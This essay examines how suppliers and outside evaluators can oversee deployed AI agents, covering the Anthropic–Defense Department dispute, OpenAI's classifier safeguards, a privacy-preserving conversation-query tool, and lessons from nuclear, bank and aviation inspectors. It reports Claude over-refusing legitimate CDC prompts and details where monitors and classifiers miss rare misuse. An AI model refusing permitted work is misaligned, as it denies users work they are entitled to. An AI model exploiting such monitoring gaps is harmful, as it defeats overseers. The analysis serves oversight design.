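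An agent consists of a model and software that gives the model text to read and carries out the actions it chooses. Suppose a retailer uses an agent to pay invoices, and the model runs on the supplier's computers. Every invoice the agent reads and every payment it requests then passes through those computers, where a monitor could detect the agent paying the same invoice twice and block the next request. The supplier would not see whether the bank made the payment or whether a manager had approved it by phone, because the retailer and its bank keep those records.

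The retailer might insist on a contract that bars the supplier from keeping any data. The supplier could still check each request as it came in. But if the retailer found signs of fraud in June, the supplier would have no records from March to search. It would also have trouble spotting a fraud spread over hundreds of small payments that each look normal.

If the retailer buys the model through a cloud platform or an integrator (a firm that builds systems from other companies' products), the supplier may see only what that firm passes on. If the retailer runs the model on its own machines, the supplier has to rely on what the retailer reports.

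| Where the model runs | What the supplier can see | Who holds the logs | Who can stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's own service | Text going into and out of the model | Supplier for that text, customer for what the agent did with it | Either |
| Supplier's service, no data kept | The same text, but only as it passes through | Customer | Either, though the supplier can act only on what it notices at the time |
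| Cloud platform or integrator | What the intermediary passes on | Intermediary and customer | Intermediary or customer; the supplier usually has to go through them |
| Customer's own or classified systems | What the customer reports | Customer | Customer |

A contract can change this, for example by giving the supplier a right to ask for the customer's logs.

The US government has used Anthropic's Claude models in more than one of these ways, and a lawsuit has made many details public. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, a version for national security work, reaches the Defense Department through partner platforms. Claude Gov's monitor gives prompts a risk score but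 cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Officials may well read them, but Anthropic would learn of a worrying score only if someone told it.

Anthropic can also train a model to refuse certain tasks, and this training keeps working wherever the model runs. But a supplier that cannot see the prompts doesn't learn how often the model refuses, or whether it refuses the right tasks. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its legitimate prompts. Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

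### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

The platforms that supplied Claude to the Defense Department (the Department of War in the court papers) had agreed to a special usage policy. By January 2026 the policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not technically enforce them or directly see how the department used Claude.

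After handing a model over to the department or its main contractor, Anthropic could not read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The model could not change by itself either. An update meant replacing it with a new model, which cloud companies and the department tested before approving it for use. Anthropic's only role in those tests was to respond to feedback and requests. Its strongest source of influence was probably its ability to withhold the next model.

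In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, neither prohibition had held back the armed forces' use of its models.

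On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise the department would label it a supply chain risk, excluding it from defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Using the Act would have removed Anthropic's option of withholding a model.

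Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Amodei said its wording applied only to using Claude directly in contracts with the department, so contractors could keep using Claude for other work.

The department based the designation on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also claimed that the company had asked for a role in approving operational decisions. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a prohibition. Even on his account, Anthropic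 would have learned of a prohibited use only if the department chose to call.

In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, and that the designation violated the statute the department had used. By then the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic could access a deployed model. Anthropic had won that point by showing it could neither see nor stop what the department did with Claude. A supplier that could effectively oversee its customer could not have used the same defence.

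A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different statute. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the California case was decided under a law about sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the Washington one covers manipulation by "any person". The Washington judges held by two to one that Anthropic had manipulated Claude's design by training restrictions into it, and that its motive did not matter. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate the design to prevent work the department considered authorised and necessary, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

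The department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it for department work. The ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

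The Washington ruling could matter to other suppliers because training is the one safeguard that still works when a supplier can't see what its agents are doing. If training a model to refuse a task counts as manipulation, the department could presumably make the same argument against any company whose models refuse work the department wants done. The department doesn't have to do so, and a supplier on good terms with it may have little to fear.

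Anthropic's leverage depended on how much the department wanted Claude. It had some leverage, since Michael was still exchanging contract drafts with Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, and wrote that they were "very close", but by then the department had another supplier.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on 27 February, the same day as Trump's order. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes parts of the contract, which lets the department use the models for "all lawful purposes", close to the wording Anthropic had rejected. In return, OpenAI keeps far more technical control than Anthropic had. The models run only in the cloud, with safeguards that OpenAI operates. These safeguards include programs called classifiers that look for prohibited uses, and OpenAI can update them.

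OpenAI says this lets it independently verify that the department does not cross three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

| | Anthropic's Claude Gov before the dispute | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediaries | Partner platforms and defence contractors | A cloud service with safeguards that OpenAI runs |
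| Limits on use | Two outright prohibitions | Lawful purposes, with specific limits tied to law and department policy |
| Technical safeguards | Safety training; a monitor whose scores Anthropic cannot see | Safety training; classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates |
| Supplier's staff | Respond to feedback and requests | Security-cleared engineers helping the department, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop" |
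| Remedy for misuse | No means of shutting the model down; could stop supplying new ones | Could terminate the contract |

The contract's limits are narrower than the red lines. The clause on weapons forbids using the models to direct autonomous weapons independently only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. If these stopped requiring it, the clause alone would no longer forbid that use. OpenAI says later changes cannot loosen the limits because the contract refers to the rules as they stand today. The quoted text gives a date for the department's directive on autonomous weapons, but it names the surveillance laws without specifying which version applies.

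On 2 March, OpenAI and the department added stronger wording that bars the intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal data the department has bought. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement.

OpenAI argues that a cloud service cannot power fully autonomous weapons, because such weapons would need a model on the device. This is convincing for a drone that has to work without a connection, but a weapon with a reliable data link could in principle take instructions from a model in a data centre. OpenAI would then depend on its classifiers and the contract.

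Surveillance is harder for a classifier to recognise. A request to match two lists of names might be payroll work or part of an effort to track citizens, and the request might not show who the people are or how the department got the data. The ban on intentional surveillance adds another difficulty, because the classifier has to infer the user's purpose from the request.

OpenAI does not say whether its classifiers block a request when they detect a problem, alert its cleared staff, or only record the event. The remedy it mentions is terminating the contract, which would also cut off every legitimate use. In a leaked memo that the court order describes, Amodei reportedly dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He is not a neutral judge, since OpenAI is a rival and his own company had just lost the department's business. But OpenAI's account includes no test results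 showing that the safeguards work.

The department had accepted from OpenAI a kind of control that it claimed to fear in Anthropic. OpenAI can update its classifiers while officials are using the model, but Anthropic could not change anything. Yet in March the government was still arguing in court that Anthropic's access to its "technical and operational warfighting infrastructure" created an unacceptable risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. By August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models, and argued instead that it did not trust Anthropic. The department was apparently more concerned about a supplier's intentions than its ability to intervene.

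### What the supplier's people on site can add

The retailer whose agent pays invoices requires a manager to approve every payment over £5,000. An engineer from the supplier who sits in the accounts department sees the manager approve 200 payments in one go at five o'clock each day without opening them. In the supplier's logs, these approvals look like careful supervision.

The engineer knows what the task is supposed to achieve and can recognise a problem before it causes a loss. They can also suggest a remedy informally, such as sending the manager only the ten most unusual payments, and perhaps change the settings the same afternoon. An auditor might take weeks to do the same, and a classifier on the supplier's computers would probably never notice the problem.

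But the engineer is there to make the agent work. If the finance director refuses to open the payment records, the engineer can't insist unless the contract includes a right to inspect them, and the supplier could lose the customer if the engineer presses the point. The engineer may also have set up the approval system, so reporting a fault in it would mean reporting a fault in their own work.

An engineer also normally has no duty to tell the public. Engineers owe confidentiality to their employer and often to the customer. In a classified setting, the security clearance that gives the supplier's staff access also restricts whom they can tell about what they see, and telling an outsider could be a crime.

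OpenAI's plan to involve cleared safety researchers as well as engineers should help, since the researchers' main job is not to get the system running. But they still work for the supplier, and keeping them "in the loop" could mean anything from having them approve sensitive uses to sending them an occasional summary. OpenAI does not say whether they can examine records on their own initiative, or what they could do if officials ignored them.

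Even asking questions can be risky for a supplier. In his memo, Michael counted it against Anthropic that its leadership had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. He later explained that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software vendor supporting the department's operations. The administrative record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the law or something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use of Claude in the operation, and before the designation Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to that use.

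After that, an engineer at a defence site might well keep a doubt to themselves. A contract could reduce the risk by naming an official who must answer the supplier's questions and by stating that asking them is not a breach. It could also let the supplier's safety staff see a random sample of the agent's work, so they would not have to wait for somebody to mention a problem.

### Querying conversations that nobody can read

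Customers often have good reasons for keeping a supplier's staff away from their records. Anthropic's tool Anthropic Insights answers questions about large numbers of conversations without showing the conversations to the person asking. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026) reports on a pilot in which three outside groups (METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford) used the tool for their own studies. Anthropic ran each group's questions on a separate sample of about 250,000 conversations from April and May.

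A researcher might ask whether Claude disagrees with the user at any point. Claude reads each conversation and answers the question. If the possible answers are fixed, the tool counts them. If the question is open-ended, the tool sorts similar answers into groups and Claude writes a description of each group. The tool drops groups with too few conversations or users, and Anthropic's staff check the descriptions before researchers receive them. The conversations stay on Anthropic's servers.

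The method can reveal common habits. The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations people were delegating consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. METR's sample of coding conversations spanned the release of a new model, so METR could compare usage before and after. Its early results suggest that newer models save users more time. A similar study could measure how often coding agents ask permission before deleting files, and whether a new model does so less often. A single customer could not easily learn this from its own records.

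The researchers could publish findings that were inconvenient for Anthropic. The company's review rights covered privacy, confidential information, accuracy, and material that could help people break its rules. It used these rights to remove or edit descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards. According to Anthropic's appendix to the post, this affected between 3% and 4.3% of conversations in each study. Anthropic told the researchers the reason for each change, but someone studying safeguards would particularly want to see the original descriptions.

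The biggest gap is that the tool can miss rare events. If one conversation in 10,000 showed an agent misusing a password, a sample of 250,000 would contain about 25 such conversations. Someone who could read the whole sample would almost certainly find one, but the tool might drop the group for being too small or merge it with another. The appendix does not state the minimum group size. In older notes on an Anthropic video, the software developer Simon Willison mentions a goal of at least 1,000 users per group. With that minimum, and one conversation per user, the misuse would need to appear in one conversation in 250 to get its own group, 40 times the rate in this example.

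A researcher who asks a yes-or-no question can sometimes work out a missing number by subtracting the published numbers from the total. They would then know that some cases existed but still could not read them.

Protecting users' privacy makes detection harder. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed, though it linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic planned to raise the minimum number of users substantially, which will hide more of the rare cases in future studies.

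The answers can also be wrong. Anthropic warns that Claude will find a fault in almost any conversation if the question assumes there is one, and that its descriptions tend to exaggerate safety problems. Suppose Claude spots all 25 cases of password misuse but also wrongly reports misuse in 1% of the other conversations. The group would contain about 2,525 conversations, enough to meet a minimum of 1,000 users. Of these, 99% would involve no misuse, but the researcher could not open any to check.

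The outside groups tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with AI models, where they could check the answers against the text. But people use WildChat more casually than Claude, and some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's conversations. Anthropic removed one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected that the wording had misled Claude. Anthropic checked the accuracy of the tool's descriptions of what conversations were about, but not of its judgements about how Claude behaved, which an overseer would need. It strongly advises against using the tool's groups of conversations to measure how common a harm is.

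The pilot included no data from business customers, whether they used Anthropic's Team or Enterprise plans or connected their own software to Claude. Anthropic treats linking an identifiable organisation to its private activities as a harm the tool should prevent, so a supplier could not use these results to find out which customer's agents were misbehaving. A firm with 300 employees would also be too small to make up a group of 1,000 users.

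A customer could run the same kind of query on its own agents' records, and it would not need a minimum group size because it would be looking at its own data. Its staff could open the flagged conversations, discard the false alarms and tell the supplier how many real cases remained. The supplier would get more useful numbers than the pilot produced, but it would have to trust the customer to check properly and report what it found.

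## Have resident inspectors worked in other industries?

Government inspectors at American nuclear plants, large banks and aircraft factories don't need the host's consent to work on site, whereas embedded evaluators and a supplier's engineers do. The inspectors' regulators can also penalise the host or restrict its business.

| | Nuclear plants | Largest banks | Boeing's factories |
|---|---|---|---|
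| What inspectors see | Control rooms, logbooks, tests, repairs, planning meetings | Accounts, loan files, risk reports, managers | Assembly work, parts, quality records |
| How long they stay | Full-time, for up to seven years at one plant | All year round | Mostly scheduled audits before 2024; more inspectors on site since then |
| What the regulator can do | Order changes, impose fines, shut a plant | Order changes, impose fines, remove managers | Ground aircraft, limit production, take back powers it has delegated |

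### Two inspectors at every nuclear plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps at least two resident inspectors at each American nuclear power plant. They start the day in the control room and then attend the plant's planning meeting. Later they may read the operators' logbook, watch a repair or a safety test, check that the plant has fixed earlier faults, and ask employees whether anything worries them. They sometimes inspect at night or at weekends. If they find something serious, they tell the operators and their own managers, and the NRC considers enforcement action, so inspectors don't have to persuade the plant on their own.

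US nuclear inspectors used to travel from five regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time at the sites, according to GAO's *Is It Working* (1979), a report by Congress's audit agency. A trial of resident inspectors began in 1974. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island sped up the program's expansion, and by 1981 every operating plant had resident inspectors, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

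The NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* says resident inspectors have "directly contributed to plant safety". This is plausible but hard to measure, because since 1981 researchers have had no group of similar American plants without residents for comparison, and the industry changed in many other ways after Three Mile Island. The programme does show that a regulator can keep inspectors inside private sites for decades.

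### What happened when the supervisors quit

Research on banking offers better evidence that supervision changes what companies do. In *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, Kandrac and Schlusche (2018) studied thrifts (savings and loan associations), which mainly financed homes. In September 1983 the body that supervised thrifts in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas, chiefly for better transport links. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned rather than move. Only two of those who stayed worked in the field, and they divided almost 500 thrifts between them.

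Examinations per thrift fell by 28%, and most of the remaining ones took part of a day instead of several days. The rules on what thrifts could do stayed the same. Federally chartered thrifts in other districts followed identical rules under normal supervision, so Kandrac and Schlusche could use them to estimate what would have happened without the move:

effect = (change in the affected district) − (change in other districts)

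This comparison works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate. They had moved in parallel in the year before the relocation. The outcome was the share of a thrift's assets in three risky kinds of investment: commercial property loans, land and construction loans, and subsidiaries doing business the thrift itself could not.

The share rose by about 5 percentage points more in the affected district than elsewhere, or about 3.5 points after adjusting for the local economy and each thrift's finances. By the end of 1985 the estimate exceeded 7 points. These increases were large, since the share was 7.5% of assets at the start of the period, according to an earlier version of the paper (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2017). Thrifts also had little capacity to absorb losses. By the mid-1980s their average net worth, on a strict measure, was below 1% of assets, so losing one-seventh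 of an extra 7 points would have wiped it out.

Oil doesn't seem to explain the result. Texas had an energy-driven property boom, but leaving it out hardly changed the result. Thrifts in Arkansas also took on more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri, though oil mattered little to either state's economy. Similar commercial banks in the same district, which had a different supervisor, showed no such pattern.

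At the beginning of 1986, other districts agreed to lend 250 staff for six weeks. Examinations more than tripled from their 1985 number and the additional risk-taking stopped, but much of the damage had already been done. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) conclude that weaker oversight made thrifts more likely to fail, and made failures more expensive partly because insolvent thrifts stayed open longer.

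### Being there or coming often?

The thrift study is strong evidence that supervision affects conduct, but it can't show whether inspectors need to be on site permanently, because the frequency and length of visits changed together. Both fell after the move, and both rose again with the 1986 reinforcements.

The thrifts' overseers also lost authority. Examiners at the time checked the books and reported facts, but could not ask for corrections. Supervisors could judge the quality of loans and press a thrift's board to act. Most of the staff who left because of the move were supervisors, so some of the extra risk may have come from this loss of authority rather than from reduced access to the thrifts.

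Kandrac and Schlusche's 2017 version summarises other studies that isolate parts of the question:

- Rezende and Wu used rules that set how often a bank must have an examination. More examinations went with fewer loan losses and late payments.
- Gopalan and colleagues used the opening and closing of supervisors' field offices. Banks further from their supervisor borrowed more and were more likely to fail.
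- Hirtle and colleagues compared banks that received different amounts of supervisors' time. Those that received more had fewer late loans.

The first study suggests that frequent visits help, and the second suggests that having supervisors close by helps. But a nearby office also makes visits easier, so distance may matter because it reduces how often supervisors come. None of these studies compares a resident examiner with a visitor who spends the same number of hours at the bank.

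The six-week reinforcements are evidence in favour of visitors, because the extra risk-taking stopped when they arrived, even though they had no inside knowledge of the thrifts. Kandrac and Schlusche think familiarity might have strengthened the effect, and suggest it could explain why the gap between districts narrowed in later years, as newly hired supervisors got to know the thrifts.

Thrift managers knew they were making risky loans and could stop when someone was watching, but an AI company cannot stop agent misconduct it doesn't know about. More frequent visits might well make its managers less willing to run tests without a monitor, but the thrift study gives no evidence on whether visitors would find a fault that the managers had missed.

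### Should bank examiners leave the bank?

Examiners stationed at large national banks may look into all of a bank's affairs and question its staff under oath, but they can still fail to act on what they know. In January 2010, examiners at Wells Fargo discussed with the bank some 700 whistleblower complaints about employees gaming their sales targets. The scandal over accounts that customers had never asked for broke in 2016. The following year the regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, reviewed its own work and found no record that its examiners had investigated the root cause of the complaints.

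One argument for moving bank examiners to the regulator's offices is that they mostly work with records, which they can read anywhere. Examiners of different banks could sit together and notice that two banks value the same kind of loan differently. They would also have less of the daily contact that can lead an examiner to adopt the bank's point of view.

However, examiners based off site would lose the quick answers and casual remarks they get from working near traders. A regulator could keep much of this benefit by basing examiners in its own offices and letting them visit without notice. This is harder to arrange for AI evaluators because AI companies worry about security.

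### Boeing's employees as government inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates some of its checks to manufacturers' employees, partly to ease its workload. At Boeing, employees in a special unit inspect aircraft on the FAA's behalf. They can also issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that an aircraft is safe to fly and are the last step before delivery. Boeing must let them do this work without pressure, though it pays them and wants to deliver its planes.

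The FAA took over from Boeing the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, after two crashes that killed 346 people, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production problems. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), Boeing could present a plane to its own inspectors at any time, which might leave them too little time to inspect it before the delivery date, but FAA inspectors made Boeing schedule inspections in advance.

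The Inspector General, who audits the FAA from within the Department of Transportation, reviewed 34 allegations of pressure on Boeing employees who act on the FAA's behalf. The FAA had left 15 of the allegations unresolved for more than a year.

In August 2023, FAA officials nevertheless began a request to give the certificates back to Boeing. The official who drafted it said that quality had steadily improved. The Inspector General analysed that official's own data on the 737 and found that the number of problems per final inspection had risen by about 0.09 a month between December 2020 and July 2023, a total increase of nearly three per inspection. Managers who supported the request did not know that another group in their own branch of the FAA was investigating pressure on Boeing's employees.

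### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, before senior officials had approved the request, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 shortly after take-off. The panel, called a door plug, fills the space for an exit that some airlines don't need. Boeing workers had opened it to repair rivets, and four bolts that should have held it in place were missing afterwards.

The NTSB, which investigates American air accidents, reports in *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* that nobody had properly documented the work on a Boeing door plug, so no quality inspection took place. An audit that sampled jobs from Boeing's records would also have missed the work on the plug.

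Direct inspection did not prevent the accident either. Boeing delivered the plane in October 2023, when only FAA employees could issue certificates for the 737 MAX, so one of them presumably approved it. That approval most likely came after the cabin wall had covered the plug. To catch the problem, someone would have had to look at the plug at the right point in assembly.

The NTSB blamed Boeing's training, guidance and oversight of its workers, and named the FAA's ineffective surveillance and audit planning as a contributing factor. The FAA had not been idle. Over three years it had carried out more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers, when its rules required only 54. The Inspector General found several reasons why these audits had not solved the problems:

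- Inspectors largely chose what to audit themselves and tended to pick work they already knew.
- They usually came at scheduled times during the first shift on weekdays, although some work happened only on other shifts. Boeing could also change its schedule without notice.
- The FAA had no list of the processes it had already audited. Final assembly of the 737 and 787 alone involved more than 6,800.
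- Boeing's data showed which areas and shifts at its 787 plant had to redo work. When inspectors assessed that plant's risks, they didn't ask for the data.

Inspectors also treated related faults as separate. They recorded 107 failures in inspection and testing at the 737 factory over those three years and classified only three as systemic. One failure they called isolated involved faulty work instructions that Boeing used on every plane.

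They missed a larger problem with the 787. A supplier should inspect the first part from a new production process to show that the process works. Only one of seven sections of the 787's body had a complete inspection of this kind, and it was the only one without reported manufacturing errors. Neither Boeing nor the FAA had noticed until the Inspector General looked.

The FAA had legal powers and conducted hundreds of audits, yet Boeing itself disclosed about 63% of the nearly 1,100 cases of non-compliance that the agency opened over the period. Companies that promptly report an accidental violation and fix it can avoid a fine.

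### Two dozen inspectors in the factory

In June 2024 the FAA's administrator, Mike Whitaker, told senators that his agency had been "too hands-off". It had relied too much on paperwork audits and too little on inspections, according to ABC News' *The head of the FAA says his agency was too hands-off*.

By then the FAA had changed its approach. Fortune (2024) reported that for a six-week audit early in the year, the agency placed about two dozen inspectors in Boeing's 737 factory and perhaps half a dozen at Spirit AeroSystems, which makes the planes' bodies. At the June hearing, a senator cited news reports that the FAA had identified 97 failures to meet its standards at Boeing and 21 at Spirit. According to Roll Call (2024), the FAA had completed 298 audits of the two companies in the previous two years.

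The FAA kept more inspectors on site afterwards. Whitaker (2024) says in his written testimony, *FAA Oversight of Aviation Manufacturing*, that they would talk more with employees, carry out extra inspections at critical points in production and check the quality figures Boeing reported. The FAA also stopped Boeing from increasing 737 MAX production until quality improved.

In September 2025 the FAA began letting Boeing issue certificates again for some aircraft, in alternate weeks with the FAA. Over eight months both found comparable production quality, and on 20 July 2026 Boeing regained the right to certify all its 737 MAX and 787 planes, according to the FAA (2026). This comparison is better evidence than the FAA had in 2023. But Boeing's employees presumably knew that the FAA would compare their results with its own, and both sets of inspectors could have missed the same hidden faults.

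The added inspectors' contribution to any improvement is also hard to measure, because the production limit and Boeing's own safety plan took effect at around the same time. In November, the Inspector General opened a new audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers and suppliers, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026).

### What carries over to AI agents

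AI evaluators can avoid some of the FAA's mistakes. The break-in at Hugging Face began on a Saturday and lasted until Monday, so a team that inspected only during weekday office hours would have been absent for most of it. AI evaluators could run automated tests overnight, or come in at odd hours as nuclear inspectors do. They should also keep a list of what they have examined, and ask which teams' agents cause the most alerts or need the most repeated work.

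AI companies could improve on the FAA's comparison with Boeing by having their own reviewers and the outside evaluators judge the same random sample of agent transcripts without seeing each other's answers. Unlike comparing alternate weeks, this would reveal cases that one group caught and the other missed. It would not reveal cases that both missed, unless someone had planted known examples in the sample.

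Being on site helps an inspector less with AI agents than with a reactor. A nuclear inspector can see a leaking pipe or a skipped step without asking for a record, but an evaluator in an AI company's office needs an account on the right systems to see any of the agents' work.

Software also changes much faster than a power plant. An inspector who spends a year learning how a reactor works can use most of that knowledge for the rest of the posting. Brundage and colleagues warn that even an accurate conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, so AI evaluators must spend more of their time relearning the systems.

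Few people have the necessary skills. The NRC has about 150 resident inspectors and recruits them from the navy's nuclear programme, the industry and universities. They train extensively, must satisfy a qualification board of at least three people, and take refresher courses on their type of reactor every three years. AI evaluation has no established equivalent, though Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors. Recruiting from AI companies would be faster, but those evaluators would bring some of their hosts' assumptions with them.

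The biggest difference is that embedded evaluators hold no public office. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the day after the door plug failed, but METR can't order Anthropic to stop an unmonitored agent. Legally, METR is closer to the thrift examiners, who relied on someone else to get problems corrected.

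## Can overseers stay independent of the organisation they oversee?

The examiners at Wells Fargo had access and legal powers, but apparently did not look into the cause of the complaints they knew about. Overseers sometimes hold back because of capture, which means they have come to serve the interests of the organisation they oversee. This can happen without bribery if the overseer depends on the organisation's fees, needs its permission to keep working, hopes for a job there, or has come to see things the way its staff do.

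### Payment, access, jobs and familiarity

External auditors face the most financial pressure because their firms depend on repeat business. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of supplier factories and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when its buyer did. Factories that pay for their own audits may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that payment caused the difference. For overseers who work on site, the pressure depends on who pays them. METR takes no fee from the companies it assesses, but Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture, and a supplier's on-site staff are paid by a firm that needs the customer's business.

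An evaluator who takes no money from an organisation still depends on it for access. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in an interview with CNBC (2026) whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after an unfavourable report. An evaluator of the most advanced AI who loses access to one organisation has only a handful of others to approach, whereas an accountant who loses a client has thousands.

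The companies can also limit evaluators' access without refusing it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes SecureBio's work on OpenAI's Astra before its release. OpenAI agreed to five business days but gave SecureBio four. Independent work often needs at least 20, according to the evaluators' own standard, AEF-1. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

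Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied the same problem in 12 African evaluation projects. Teams that designed their own tests but relied on others for computing power, funding or models were at most partly independent. Drawing on earlier research, they argue that such evaluators may avoid findings that could jeopardise their future access, even if nobody asks them to. This pressure is probably strongest on site, where the evaluators' passes, laptops and accounts all belong to the host.

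Evidence is mixed on whether the prospect of a job with the organisation they oversee makes overseers lenient. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, found that before changing jobs, credit analysts rated their future employers more favourably than other agencies did. But in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) found that more American bank regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was strict. This fits badly with the idea that banks reward leniency, and they may instead want people who know the rules.

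Jobs at AI companies are a tempting alternative for AI evaluators. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, Barnes, who heads METR, says it has to hire people who might otherwise work at those companies. METR offers base salaries competitive with theirs, according to its *Careers* page, which reduces the temptation, but base salary doesn't include shares. Overseers who work on site are more exposed to this temptation than auditors, because they work every day beside the managers who could hire them.

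Familiarity also affects people on site most, though it can affect auditors too. Short and colleagues found that auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had audited before. An evaluator who has watched an engineer work until midnight to repair a monitor may find it hard to report that the monitor is still inadequate.

### What honest reporting has to be worth

Jean Tirole (1986), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, modelled a principal who cannot watch a supervised party and relies on a supervisor to do it. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence of a problem. It can hide this evidence but cannot invent any. The supervised party benefits if the evidence stays hidden, so it may offer the supervisor a favour.

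In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), Tirole and Jean-Jacques Laffont included the cost of passing the favour. Suppose the supervised party gains a stake *S* from silence, and that a favour worth 1 to the supervisor costs the supervised party 1 + λ. The extra λ covers things like the risk of discovery, or the waste in giving a gift instead of cash. Since the supervised party will spend at most *S*, the supervisor can receive at most *S*/(1 + λ). If honest reporting is worth *w* to the supervisor, no favour can tempt it as long as

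*w* ≥ *S*/(1 + λ).

With a stake of 10 and λ = 1, honest reporting must be worth at least 5 to the supervisor. If it were worth only 4, the supervised party could offer a favour worth 4.5 to the supervisor, at a cost of 9. The supervisor's silence would then leave the supervisor better off by 0.5 and the supervised party better off by 1. Once honest reporting is worth 5, no favour leaves both better off.

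A cash bribe has a high λ because both sides risk prosecution. If λ were 4, the threshold would fall to 2. A consulting contract costs the host much less because the host gets useful work in return. Suppose a contract brings the auditor's firm a profit of 1, while the host pays only 0.5 more than the work is worth to it. Then λ is −0.5 and the threshold rises to 20, twice the stake. Laffont and Tirole had costly favours in mind, but by the same arithmetic a legitimate contract can be more dangerous than a bribe.

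Another month of access to a model may be very valuable to an evaluator and require little from the company beyond staff time, unless the work exposes valuable secrets. The company can influence the evaluator without offering anything. An evaluator who knows that an agreement ends in four months can work out that critical findings might affect whether the agreement is renewed.

A principal can make honesty more valuable by checking reports and punishing false ones. If someone rechecks one report in five, and a supervisor caught lying loses future work worth 25, honesty is worth 5 on average. The principal can also reduce the stake, for example by letting a company that promptly reports a fault correct it without a heavy penalty, but that may weaken the incentive to avoid faults.

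In the voluntary AI arrangements, it's unclear who the principal is. The public wants honest reports but doesn't hire the evaluators or set their rewards. The evaluators' incentive to be honest has to come from their reputation, their donors' approval or their own sense of duty. The money at stake may be far larger than these small organisations' budgets. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to CNBC, and a finding that delayed a major model could easily cost its developer more than that.

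### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with a high potential to pollute must submit a yearly environmental audit. Plants normally choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that tested a different system. The experiment covered 473 plants over two years, and the researchers chose about half of them at random for the new system.

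| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random assignment |
| Who pays | The plant, at a fee it negotiates | A central fund, at a fixed fee |
| Who checks the readings | Usually nobody | Independent engineers, who repeat a random sample |
| What the auditor earns more for | Keeping the client | Accuracy, from the second year |

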